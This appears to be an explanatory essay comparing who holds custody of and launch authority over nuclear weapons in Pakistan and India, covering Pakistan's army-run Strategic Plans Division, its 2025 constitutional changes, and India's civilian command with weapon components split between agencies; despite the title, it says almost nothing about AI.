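# Who Holds the Nuclear Weapons in Pakistan, India and Israel, and What It Suggests about Control of AI

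## What it means to hold a nuclear weapon

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. North Korea joined the treaty but still built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that these three owned about 450 of the world's roughly 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

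Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and a secretariat run by the military manages and guards them. It has about 170 warheads.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but could not deliver a bomb by aircraft until about 1988. It has kept its weapons under a civilian chain of command, with different groups holding the parts. It has about 190 warheads, and the number is growing.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy scholars call opacity. Its leaders gave the weapons project to a secret civilian agency under the prime minister. Israel probably has about 90 warheads.

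Pakistan, India and Israel are in much the same legal position, but they chose different keepers for their nuclear weapons. A country's type of government and the balance of power between its civilian leaders and its army may determine who holds the weapons. The main rival explanation is threats from abroad. The question of who holds a powerful technology now has practical importance for AI too, because all three countries are acquiring advanced AI and someone in each will have to hold it.

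### Custody, authority and capability

In ordinary speech, "holding" a nuclear weapon can mean several different things. Custody is physical possession of the weapon or its parts, which includes storing, guarding and servicing them. Launch authority is the legal or recognised right to order its use. Use capability is the practical ability to fire it, with or without that right.

Suppose that a small country has a single missile, in a silo with its warhead fitted. A major has custody of the missile, because the major commands the soldiers who guard and service it. A captain has use capability, because the captain sits at the only console that can fire it, in a bunker some kilometres away. The president has launch authority, because the constitution gives no one else the right to order a launch. The major can neither order a launch nor carry one out. The captain can fire the missile without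 an order, but the president cannot have it fired if a bomb has cut the line to the bunker.

Real arsenals also split the authority to launch from the ability to launch. Each British prime minister, on taking office, writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine and tells the commander what to do if contact with the government fails. The decision belongs to the prime minister, but the crew has everything on board that it needs to launch, and no coded lock prevents it from doing so. In their chapter on command and control in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (edited by Narang and Sagan, 2022), Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver describe the military custodians in such a system as having the ability to use the weapons at any time, "even if not the authority" to do so.

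One country can also have custody of nuclear weapons that another country's aircraft would deliver. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and in a war Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft would carry some of them. Until then the US Air Force keeps custody of the bombs, and the allied squadrons do not possess them.

### Always and never

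A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when it orders their use, even after an enemy has struck first. It also wants them never to go off without an order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that serve one aim undermine the other.

On the "always" side, the main fear is decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders who could order retaliation or cuts them off from the forces that would carry it out. Destroying the warheads and launchers would have much the same effect. On the "never" side, Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* distinguishes accidents, which come from mishandling or bad design, from unauthorised use. A sane commander whose position is about to fall might fire a weapon without authorisation rather than let the enemy capture it.

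Governments have several ways of protecting the "never" side, and all of them cost time.

The crudest safeguard is to keep the weapon in pieces. A bomb cannot explode without its pit, the core of fissile material, so storing the pits separately makes theft or mutiny much harder. Leaders can also keep complete warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft, which specialists call de-mating. South Africa, which built six bombs and had dismantled them all by 1991, kept each bomb in two halves, in separate vaults, away from the aircraft. To bring the halves together, the president had to give simultaneous orders to two ministers, who then passed codes down parallel chains that included the armed forces, the atomic energy corporation and the state arms maker. This prevented anyone from using a bomb on impulse, but it also made the bombs slow to use. In a war, people have to fetch the parts, move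 them to the launcher and join them while an enemy may be looking for the convoy.

Two-person rules restrict people rather than hardware. No one may open a vault or start a launch alone, so a single rogue or unstable officer cannot do either. But both officers must be present, alive and in agreement, and each additional signature a procedure requires adds a person whom an attack can remove.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into the warhead. Whoever has the warhead must enter the right code, within a limited number of tries, before it will arm. PALs delay use rather than prevent it, as Narang (2019) points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), and a person with enough skill and time might get round even a modern one. Their great advantage is that they separate possession from control. Leaders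 can send complete weapons out to the troops, where an enemy will find them harder to destroy, and still decide whether they can be used by keeping the code. The drawback is that the troops cannot use the weapons if communications fail and the code does not reach them. Britain's armed forces successfully resisted such locks, and so kept unimpeded control of their weapons.

How much a delay matters depends partly on geography. Christopher Clary, in another chapter of the Narang and Sagan volume, observes that missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive so quickly that radar warning may leave no time to decide on retaliation, let alone launch it. Neither government can count on acting before a missile lands, so each has to consider what would still work afterwards and whether to make its weapons ready beforehand.

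### When leaders hand over the ability to fire

Scholars of the Cold War sorted countries into those with assertive control, where political leaders tightly restricted use of the weapons, and those with delegative control, where military commanders could fire them. Narang used these terms extensively in his earlier work but has since grown uneasy with them. Somebody other than the head of government has to fire the weapon, so every government that means to use its arsenal must give up use capability at some point, and countries differ in when they do so. Arceneaux uses the same reasoning to arrive at the three types below.

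| Type of control | Weapons in peacetime | Coded locks | When commanders gain use capability | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Parts separate and dispersed | Extensive | Late in a crisis | Decapitation |
| Conditional | Parts separate but close together | Possible to bypass | Early in a crisis | Unintended escalation |
| Delegative | Assembled, with warheads fitted | Few or none | Already in peacetime | Accidental or unauthorised use |

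China was for decades the clearest case of assertive control. It stored warheads away from missiles, and according to Narang its leaders would probably have given a missile unit the ability to fire only along with the order to do so. Such a system fails safe, because the weapons stay where they are if command breaks down. This is reassuring in peacetime, but in a war an enemy who can destroy the command system may not need to destroy the weapons. Such an attack, called decapitation, is the characteristic danger of assertive control. A government that accepts this risk needs communications that will survive a nuclear attack, and it cannot fully test them in advance.

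Delegative control carries the opposite risk, a launch that nobody ordered. Britain's submarines could retaliate even if London were destroyed, and the safeguard against an unordered launch is almost entirely the crews' professionalism. Narang suggests that two very different kinds of government might accept this arrangement. One has great confidence in its officers and procedures, and may grow complacent about a small risk that adds up over the years. The other is so afraid of losing contact with its forces that it won't wait for a crisis to delegate control. He thinks that probably no country is in the second position today.

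Conditional control is a compromise that keeps weapons locked away in peacetime and readies them when trouble starts. Its weakness is the changeover. When soldiers begin to join warheads to missiles, an enemy cannot know whether they are doing so purely for defence, and has a reason to strike before they finish. Officers also gain influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders most need room to back down. The changeover takes place in the confusion of a crisis, and the units involved may have little practice in handling the weapons. Unintended escalation is therefore the characteristic danger of conditional control, although unauthorised use also becomes a worry once the weapons have left storage.

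Arceneaux and Feaver class India and Israel as assertive, and Narang places Pakistan among the countries that would hand over use capability early in a crisis. These labels are simplifications, because one country can run different systems for different weapons. For example, a submarine that leaves port with complete missiles may take use capability to sea, whatever the rule on land.

The three types classify how leaders give the military the ability to use nuclear weapons, but not who has custody of them. Under assertive control, an army may guard every warhead in the country if politicians keep the codes or a civilian agency keeps the pits. The types also don't correspond neatly to forms of government. Democratic Britain has trusted its navy with the ability to fire at any time, while China's one-party state long withheld that ability from its missile troops until the last moment. Democracy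 therefore does not by itself produce tighter control. Relations between civilian leaders and the army may still matter, and they differ a good deal from one democracy to another.

### How thin the evidence is

Even the size of the arsenals is an inference. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026) reports the newest estimate for India from the Federation of American Scientists, which starts from plutonium. By that estimate, India had produced about 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 2026, give or take 170, enough for 140 to 225 warheads at around four kilograms each. Analysts then consider how many launchers India has, assuming it is unlikely to build many more warheads than it could deliver, and settle on 190. The plutonium-based range depends heavily on the amount assumed per warhead. At five kilograms instead of four, the middle of the range drops from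 about 180 warheads to fewer than 150.

For Israel, the two methods give different results. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated with figures for 2026) estimates that Israel has enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but puts its total at 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles and on American intelligence estimates. It notes that neither Pakistan's government nor Western governments publish anything about Pakistan's arsenal. SIPRI and the Federation agree on all three countries' totals, but this is weak corroboration because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the work on both sets of figures. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states have shifted towards greater secrecy in recent years.

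The tables also don't show which agency has custody of the warheads. The Federation's analysts define a country's "military stockpile" as the warheads in the custody of its military, and they list all 90 Israeli and all 190 Indian warheads under that heading. But the category is meant to separate usable weapons from retired ones.

The evidence on control of nuclear weapons in Pakistan and India consists largely of official statements and the recollections of retired officers. Arceneaux interviewed political and military figures in both countries, which most writers on the subject have not done. Still, people who ran a nuclear arsenal have reasons to describe it as tightly controlled, especially to foreigners who worry about theft. If their government wants its enemy to fear early nuclear use, they may instead have a reason to hint that control is loose.

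Analysts fill gaps in the testimony by inference. Narang says that many descriptions of command and control are deduced from a country's broader nuclear strategy, and calls himself the worst offender. If a scholar infers from a country's early-use strategy that its commanders receive use capability early, that country cannot then count as evidence that early-use strategies cause early delegation. Direct evidence about custody, from documents or witnesses, deserves more weight than such an inference, even when the evidence is old.

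Israel is the hardest case because no official there can confirm that the weapons exist, and the public account is mainly one historian's reconstruction. That historian, Avner Cohen, himself writes that "virtually nothing is publicly known" about the command structure. Arceneaux and Feaver cite Cohen for the 1962 decision to keep nuclear planning apart from the army's conventional operations, for the civilian control that followed, and for a coded lock that Israel probably developed in the 1980s. They rely on a journalist, Seymour Hersh, for the claim that civilians had custody of the nuclear cores in the early years. Cohen and Hersh may well be right, but there is seldom an independent source to check them against.

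## Pakistan: an arsenal held by the army

After its 1998 tests, India focused on announcing a doctrine for nuclear use, while Pakistan kept its doctrine vague and publicised its chain of command. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Feroz Hassan Khan (2019) concludes that the military has in effect directed Pakistan's system since 1977, whoever was in office, although a prime minister officially heads it. Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier, which makes this unflattering conclusion more believable.

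### How the programme passed to the army

Until 1971 Pakistan had only a civil nuclear programme. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission ran it and answered directly to the head of government. In December of that year Pakistan lost a war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. A civilian, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, replaced the ruling generals. In January 1972 he gathered scientists in the city of Multan and set them to work on a bomb.

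Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a civilian politician, and his scientists controlled the project for its first five years. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission soon had a competitor, a laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, where the metallurgist A. Q. Khan enriched uranium using centrifuges based on designs he had brought back from the Netherlands. Army engineers built the laboratory, so the army was involved in the programme before it took control.

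In July 1977 General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto, who was hanged two years later. Zia became president while remaining army chief, and he supervised the weapons programme himself, with a committee of senior ministers to coordinate the commission and the laboratory. The programme had always answered to the head of government, so the army's commander gained control of it by taking over the government, without needing a law or a decision about custody.

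Control of the nuclear programme could have returned to civilians the same way. Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988, and the civilian chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, became president. Bhutto's daughter Benazir won the election that November. Before taking office, she accepted terms from the army and the new president that, in outline, required her to leave the nuclear programme, policy on Afghanistan and the army's internal affairs alone. By several accounts, she learned more about Pakistan's bomb from a CIA briefing in Washington in 1989 than from her own officials.

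The president, prime minister and army chief then shared power in what Pakistanis called a "troika". Benazir Bhutto and her rival Nawaz Sharif each governed twice in the next decade, and Feroz Khan describes their control over nuclear policy as nominal. The clearest handover to the army came in July 1993, without a coup, when a power struggle ended with the president and Sharif both resigning. Before he left, Ishaq Khan, a civilian, gave authority over all nuclear matters to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, who assigned the work to a directorate at army headquarters. Elections later that year produced a new prime minister and a new president, but the programme stayed with Waheed.

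Prime ministers still presided over the cabinet's defence committee, which debated nuclear testing several times in May 1998 before Pakistan went ahead. Elected leaders could therefore take part in a major nuclear decision without having custody of the weapons.

### The National Command Authority

The army's nuclear secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), was operating by March 1999, when Sharif was again prime minister and some months before General Pervez Musharraf's coup. Military management of the arsenal thus took its present form under an elected government.

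Musharraf announced the National Command Authority in February 2000, with the SPD as its secretariat and two committees under it. The Employment Control Committee deals with doctrine and use, and the foreign minister is its deputy chairman. The Development Control Committee builds up the forces. Its deputy chairman was the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a post dating from 1976 whose holder coordinated the army, navy and air force. The head of government chaired both committees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Command Authority*. In 2000 that was Musharraf, who was also still army chief. The prime minister now holds the chair.

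For almost eight years this structure had no basis in law. Musharraf supplied one late in 2007, when he was giving up command of the army but meant to stay on as president. On 13 December, two days before he lifted a state of emergency, he issued an ordinance that made the president chairman of the National Command Authority and the prime minister vice chairman, and allowed the chairman to delegate any or all of his powers to the director general of the SPD. The timing suggests that Musharraf wanted to keep the chairmanship after he left the army. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, found too little public evidence to tell whether he also changed the original design.

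Musharraf lost the presidency in August 2008. His successor, Asif Ali Zardari, handed the chairmanship of the National Command Authority to the prime minister, and in 2010 parliament turned the amended ordinance into the National Command Authority Act. The act gives the authority "complete command and control over all nuclear and space related technologies", as quoted in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper. On paper, then, launch authority belongs to a committee under an elected chairman. But Feroz Khan argues that the act wrote the military's existing control into law, because the chairman can delegate his powers to the chairman of the joint chiefs or to the head of the SPD.

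### The A. Q. Khan affair

While the generals were building this structure, Pakistan had the worst known failure of nuclear custody in any country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. From the late 1980s until 2003, A. Q. Khan and his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a warhead design to Libya. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, but the trade continued until October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

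A. Q. Khan, the director of the laboratory, sent drawings, machines, material and know-how out of Pakistan, though no warhead went missing. Vaults and guards offer little protection against a director, because he is authorized to enter the building.

How much the army knew remains in dispute. Feroz Khan blames loose oversight, which Musharraf took several years to tighten. A. Q. Khan later alleged that senior officers had approved the dealings with North Korea, which was selling Pakistan missiles at the time. The government denied this, and no trial tested either account. Both accounts damage the claim that weapons are safest with soldiers, because the army, which had overseen the programme since 1977, either did not know what the programme's most important laboratory was doing or was itself responsible for the leak.

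### How the SPD works

A three-star army general heads the Strategic Plans Division, and more than a hundred officers from the three services staff it. They plan nuclear operations, direct weapons development, store the warheads, prepare budgets and advise diplomats on arms control. They also set policy for nuclear power and for nuclear techniques in farming and medicine. Feroz Khan thinks no other nuclear-armed state has a body like it.

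Part of the SPD's reach is meant to prevent the kind of autonomy A. Q. Khan had. The 2007 ordinance put the National Command Authority in charge of supervising the budgets and projects of the atomic energy commission, the Kahuta laboratory, the space agency and the organisation that develops missiles. The SPD does this work as the authority's secretariat. These bodies had previously reported to different ministries or, in practice, to nobody.

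The SPD's Security Division guards the sites. The 2010 act allows the National Command Authority to arm this force itself, and published estimates put its strength above 20,000. After the A. Q. Khan affair, the SPD also tightened its screening of soldiers and scientists. Intelligence agencies check a candidate's background, finances, and political and religious sympathies before clearing him for sensitive work, and they repeat the checks at intervals. Such vetting may well catch a guard in debt or an engineer with militant friends. It is less likely to stop a national hero like Khan, whom nobody dares to question, so the closer supervision of the laboratories was probably the more important reform.

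The SPD also relies on keeping warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. In peacetime, missile and air units train with their launchers and aircraft in their own garrisons, while the warheads stay in storage under the Security Division. According to Feroz Khan, the SPD also stores essential components of the weapons separately. Each service has a strategic force command that trains the crews and maintains the equipment, but the SPD controls every movement of nuclear forces. As a result, neither a missile regiment nor the SPD holds both the warheads and the means to deliver them in peacetime.

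Keeping the parts of a bomb separate protects Pakistan against a rogue regiment, but it gives civilians no control over the weapons, because the military holds all the parts. Generals can bring the parts together by giving orders to other officers, whereas in South Africa's system two ministers had to act before anyone could join the halves of a bomb.

Codes are the last barrier, and Feroz Khan writes that Pakistan's weapons "likely have some codes built into the warheads at assembly". Once the National Command Authority had given the order, the SPD would release the codes and someone in the field would enter them. These locks are Pakistan's version of the permissive action link, and specialists call them Pak-PALs. Retired officers and outside analysts say that people with access to the weapons could bypass the locks. Khan doubts that Pakistan's control technology is comparable to what the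 Americans and Soviets used in the Cold War. Pakistan has published no design, so outsiders cannot check how hard the locks would be to bypass.

The quality of the lock on a warhead may matter less than who holds the codes. In Pakistan the SPD has the warheads and also releases the codes. A perfect lock would stop thieves and disobedient field commanders from using a warhead, but a prime minister could not rely on it to stop the SPD.

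### The prime minister's chair

Usually the SPD prepares a proposal, the senior military officer recommends it, and the prime minister approves it. The prime minister has no comparable staff of his own to suggest an alternative or tell him what the proposal leaves out.

Feroz Khan gives several signs that chairing the National Command Authority has meant little in practice. Between 2008 and 2013 the prime minister chaired it while President Zardari made the government's real decisions. Sharif's party promised in its 2013 manifesto to reform the nuclear command, but didn't do so after winning the election. Sharif turned the cabinet's defence committee into a committee on national security with the same members as the Authority, but without a large secretariat it never rivalled the SPD. In 2019, a year after Imran Khan became prime minister, there was no public evidence that the Authority had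 formally met under him to review nuclear policy.

The prime minister's role as chair still has some value. If a prime minister refused to authorise a launch, officers who went ahead would know they were breaking the law. How much this protects against an unauthorised launch depends on the officers. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Pakistan overhauled its military command structure after five decades* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, reports four coups and more than three decades of direct military rule since 1947. No elected prime minister has completed a five-year term.

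### The 27th Amendment

The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), which the president signed on 13 November 2025, reorganised the courts and rewrote much of Article 243, which governs command of the armed forces. It kept the article's opening clauses, which give the federal government command of the forces. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee from 27 November and made the army chief "concurrently" Chief of Defence Forces. It also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command.

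Under Article 243(6), as enacted, the prime minister appoints this commander from the members of the Pakistan Army, on the recommendation of the army chief. Press reports had disagreed about who would choose him. The Business Standard's *Pak Army chief Asim Munir elevated again with a new powerful position*, written while the bill was before parliament, said the army chief would appoint him in consultation with the prime minister.

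The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), which the president signed a day later, sets the terms of the post. The commander must be an army general, which rules out an admiral or an air marshal, and he remains a general while he holds the post. His term is three years. The prime minister may reappoint him for another three years, extend his tenure by up to three years, or both, again on the army chief's recommendation. The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reports that he can serve only one additional term, but the act allows reappointment and extension "from time to time" and sets no clear limit.

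The two laws differ slightly. Under the constitution the prime minister "shall" appoint on the army chief's recommendation, while under the Army Act he "may". Neither law provides for a prime minister who objects to the person recommended. Presumably he could delay and hope for another recommendation, but he cannot lawfully appoint someone the army chief has not recommended.

The rules for removing a commander are even less clear. The ordinary rules on a general's retirement age, length of service and removal do not apply to him during his tenure. The prime minister sets his terms and might include a dismissal clause. No court may question the appointment, a reappointment, an extension or the prime minister's use of his discretion. This protection is narrower than some summaries suggest, because the commander's conduct in office can still be challenged in court.

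Five-star officers have stronger protections. A field marshal, or his naval or air force equivalent, keeps his rank and uniform for life, has the same immunity from prosecution as the president, and can lose office only through the procedure for impeaching a president. *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), from the British research institute Chatham House, notes that this procedure requires a two-thirds majority in parliament, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister. The paper ties this protection against removal to the post of Chief of Defence Forces, but the constitution ties it to the five-star rank, so a future chief with only four stars would not have it.

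The distinction makes no difference at present, because one man has both. Asim Munir became army chief in November 2022 and field marshal in May 2025, shortly after four days of fighting with India. On 4 December 2025 he became the first Chief of Defence Forces. The amended Army Act restarted his tenure as army chief from that appointment. The new term is five years, according to *Senate passes military reforms approved under 27th Constitutional Amendment* (Ahmad, 2025), so it should run until December 2030.

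The nuclear post stayed empty for almost eight months. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz Sharif's brother, promoted Lieutenant General Aamer Raza to four-star general and made him the first Commander of the National Strategic Command. The Express Tribune's *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office* (2026) reports that he took charge three days later at the army's General Headquarters, where he called on Munir.

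Raza is a tank officer. Two retired Indian generals note in The Quint (2026) that he was eighth in seniority among the army's lieutenant generals and had never served in the SPD or the army's strategic forces command. As chief of the general staff, however, he had overseen the reorganisation that followed the amendment. Munir seems to have valued that experience more than a nuclear background.

### What became of the SPD and the National Command Authority

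The SPD survived. So did the National Command Authority, with the prime minister in the chair. What changed is the officer between them.

For nearly nine months, the 2010 act still assigned duties to the chairman of the joint chiefs, an office that no longer existed. On 20 August 2026 the cabinet approved two bills to address this, and The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026) reports that both houses passed them later that day.

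The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief, in his role as Chief of Defence Forces, wherever the 2010 act mentions the chairman. It also deletes one seat on the National Command Authority and adds one for the Commander of the National Strategic Command. The bill does not name the deleted seat, but it appears to be the army chief's old separate seat, based on the order of members in the 2007 ordinance as the Stimson Center lists them. If so, the membership changes as follows.

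| Seat on the National Command Authority | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Ministers | Foreign affairs, defence, finance, interior | Foreign affairs, defence, finance, interior |
| Senior military officer | Chairman of the joint chiefs | Army chief, as Chief of Defence Forces |
| Army | Army chief | No separate seat |
| Navy and air force | The two service chiefs | The two service chiefs |
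| Strategic forces | No seat | Commander of the National Strategic Command |

The body still has five civilian and four military members, and the head of the SPD is still its secretary. But the law now reserves two of the four military seats for the army, and one of the two officers who hold them is appointed on the other's recommendation. Previously, the chairman of the joint chiefs could in principle come from the navy or the air force, although every chairman since 1997 had been an army general.

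The substitution matters more for the SPD, which had worked under the chairman of the joint chiefs, a different person from the army chief. Once the army chief takes over the chairman's functions, the SPD answers to him, and Chatham House describes Munir as having full command over the SPD. If the 2010 act lets the prime minister delegate his nuclear powers to the chairman, as Feroz Khan reports, the prime minister can now delegate them to the army chief.

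Parliament's other bill that day, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), gives the Chief of Defence Forces "operational command and control of the Armed Forces" and makes him responsible to the federal government for it. The 2010 act gives the National Command Authority complete command of everything nuclear. Missile regiments are part of the armed forces, so lawyers could argue about which act governs them. The new act appears to prevail, because it overrides any law that conflicts with it, and it lets the president settle inconsistencies by order.

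The same act allows the Chief of Defence Forces to retire or discharge officers, except those who hold posts under Article 243. Munir can therefore use this power to dismiss the director general of the SPD, but not the Commander of the National Strategic Command, who holds a post under that article.

Pakistan has not made public how the commander and the SPD will divide their work. Neither the constitution nor the Army Act lists any duties for the commander. The Quint describes his command as an operational headquarters for the strategic forces of the three services, which would leave the SPD with policy, storage and security. That is plausible, but the SPD used to control the movement of nuclear forces as well. The commander may end up with much of the SPD's work or with little more than a title.

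### Has civilian oversight ended?

The opposition walked out of the National Assembly before the August vote. Its leader, Mahmood Khan Achakzai, had asked for two or three days to read the bills, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026* (2026). Criticism outside parliament has been broader. Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity* (November 2026), counts the changes among the most sweeping expansions of military power in Pakistan's recent history. The two retired Indian generals in The Quint expect the civilian-led authority to keep only an informational role. Indian officers have reasons to present Pakistan's army as a menace, but these two also concede that the new command should store the weapons more professionally and so reduce the risk of accidents and theft.

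JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) argues instead that the amendment formalises a dominance the military already had. The history supports this better than it supports the claim that the amendment ended civilian oversight. Before November 2025, prime ministers had no independent staff, no codes and no custody of warheads, so there was little oversight to abolish.

The government and the army present the reform as a practical necessity. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, according to DW, welcomed the amendment as a step towards institutional harmony. Officials argue that modern war moves too fast for three services to plan separately, and a retired four-star general told Dawn that Pakistan's navy learned of the 1971 war from the radio. An analysis in South Asian Voices argues that, in nuclear matters, divided bureaucracies can escalate a crisis by mistake and military programmes without firm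 oversight can act independently. According to the analysis, a single chief can prevent both, and can also give the United States, China or the Gulf states assurances that his colleagues will not contradict. Nukta, a Pakistani news site, reports that the changes maintain the oversight bodies the prime minister chairs.

The A. Q. Khan affair gives some support to the argument about oversight, since a programme that nobody fully supervised did act independently. But a single chain of command depends on the reliability of the person at the top. The old chairman of the joint chiefs was a weak check because he could not give orders to the navy or the air force, but the SPD worked under him and he was someone other than the army chief. An army chief who wanted to misuse the arsenal, or who misjudged a crisis, would once have needed the cooperation of another four-star officer with his own legal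 standing, whereas the nearest equivalent now is an officer whom the army chief recommended.

The navy and the air force have thus lost more than the prime minister has. He remains chairman, and the commander still can't be appointed without his signature. How much these powers matter will be clearer when a prime minister and an army chief disagree. Pakistan's next general election is due by early 2029. Munir will probably have more than a year of his term left when the winner takes office, and removing him will require two-thirds of parliament.

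## India: civilian command and divided parts

Pakistan's army gained control of the nuclear programme by overthrowing the government that ran it. India's army has never overthrown a government, and for decades it had no part in nuclear work. Civilian scientists designed the bombs, politicians decided whether to build them, and before 1998 nobody told the armed forces exactly how many there were. Some of the best evidence about this system comes from retired officers who think it is a bad system.

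### Why soldiers had no part in the bomb

India's civilian leaders distrusted the army before the country had a nuclear programme. Soon after independence in 1947, they abolished the post of commander-in-chief, who had been the government's main military adviser, so that no single officer could challenge them. They also put a Ministry of Defence between themselves and the services. Arceneaux finds that the same fear of a unified military kept later governments from appointing a chief of defence staff, though senior officers asked for one for decades.

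The nuclear programme developed separately. For about fifteen years it was a civil project, run by scientists and meant to produce electricity and national confidence. In 1964 China, which had defeated India in a border war two years earlier, tested a bomb. Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, thinks the exclusion of India's armed forces owed much to timing. In *Managing India's Nuclear Forces* (2012), he argues that by the time of the test the scientists' control was firmly in place, and that relations between politicians and the armed forces were so poor that soldiers were "not even at the periphery" of the discussions.

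Arun Prakash, who headed the navy from 2004 to 2006, told Arceneaux that politicians feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the military power at home. Both explanations can be true. Timing explains why scientists had the programme in 1964, but not why politicians still kept the armed services at a distance in the 1990s, when India had bombs that only the air force could deliver.

Secrecy was another reason. According to Prakash (2014) in *India's Nuclear Deterrent*, India's leaders publicly renounced nuclear weapons while authorising a secret programme to build them. Each squadron trained to carry a bomb would have made the programme harder to hide. The air force was the only service that knew anything about the weapons before 1998, and it played only a marginal part until the early 1990s.

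This slowed India down. By about 1988 it had a bomb that an aircraft could carry, but the political scientist Gaurav Kampani found that India could not deliver one reliably and safely until 1994 or 1995. Political leaders also put off setting up the routines needed to use the weapons in a war, and began only in the summer of 1999, when India and Pakistan were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir.

*Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) reports that civilians drew up detailed instructions for a nuclear war without telling the military how the weapons would be used. V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of India's military research organisation, described the plan to the American scholar Stephen Rosen in the 1990s. If a nuclear explosion destroyed New Delhi, a certain commander would go to a safe, take out a book and follow it from the first paragraph. He might have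 been reading his country's nuclear plans for the first time, whereas British submarine commanders, who also have instructions in a safe, spend their careers training with the weapons.

### The Nuclear Command Authority

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power, so it needed a more formal chain of command. In August 1999 a government advisory board published a draft doctrine that gave the prime minister or a designated successor the authority to release nuclear weapons. The present structure dates from 4 January 2003, when the Cabinet Committee on Security, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister, announced the Nuclear Command Authority.

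It did so in what the Stimson Center calls a "spare press release". India has stronger civilian control than Pakistan but less of a legal basis for it. Pakistan's parliament has passed an act that sets out each seat on its National Command Authority, while India's parliament, as Indian Defence Review points out, has passed no law on the national security system to which India's own authority belongs.

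The Nuclear Command Authority has two councils. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, which alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, under the prime minister's national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's orders. In January 2003 ministers approved appointing a commander-in-chief for the Strategic Forces Command (SFC), a new organisation drawn from all three services. The Arms Control Association reported that the commander would probably come from the air force. An order to fire would go from the Political Council through the national security adviser and then the SFC to the missile and air crews.

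The press release did not say who sat on the Political Council. Shyam Saran, a retired diplomat who led the government's advisory board, said in a speech in April 2013 that it consists of the ministers on the Cabinet Committee on Security, including those for defence, home affairs and external affairs. The three service chiefs and the commander of the SFC sit on the Executive Council. Officers can therefore advise on nuclear use but have no seat on the Political Council, which makes the decision.

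Official texts differ on whether the Political Council or the prime minister has the authority to launch. The 1999 draft gave it to the prime minister personally, while the 2003 announcement gave it to the council. The armed forces' 2017 joint doctrine, which Ramana and Borja quote, calls the council the only body that may decide nuclear questions but says the final decision on use rests "solely" with the prime minister. The difference would matter if the other ministers objected to a launch, or if the prime minister were dead. India says it has alternate chains of command for such an emergency but has never said who belongs to them, presumably to keep that information from an enemy.

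The national security adviser is the central figure in this system between meetings. He is an unelected official who chairs the Executive Council and is responsible for seeing that the prime minister's orders are carried out. The commander of the SFC reports to both him and the committee of service chiefs. Prakash noted in 2014 that the first four advisers had been diplomats or policemen with a background in intelligence. An Indian prime minister therefore hears about nuclear matters from a civilian he chose, while a Pakistani prime minister relies on the army-run SPD. But Ramana and Borja report that India's two councils seldom meet, so much depends on the adviser.

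### Who has which part

In about 2004, an Indian air force commander who decided on his own to drop a nuclear bomb on Pakistan would have had the aircraft and crews but no bomb. The Department of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, kept the pits, which are the metal cores of the warheads. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), also run by scientists, kept the other parts, such as the triggers and detonators. Neither organisation could set off a nuclear explosion with only the parts it held.

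No single agency could launch a nuclear weapon, because none had all the components. The analyst Ashley Tellis, who studied the arrangement in 2001, called it a "super-PAL" because it served the same purpose as a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a weapon.

To assemble a weapon, an Indian general would have needed help from two civilian organisations he did not command, whereas Pakistan's military has all the parts. South Africa's two vaults and Israel's early arrangements worked on a similar principle to India's.

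India probably has coded locks as well. Retired officers and officials told Arceneaux that technical controls exist and are important, though none described how they work. For any type of weapon, a crew would apparently have to enter a code in the last steps before use, and a central authority keeps the codes.

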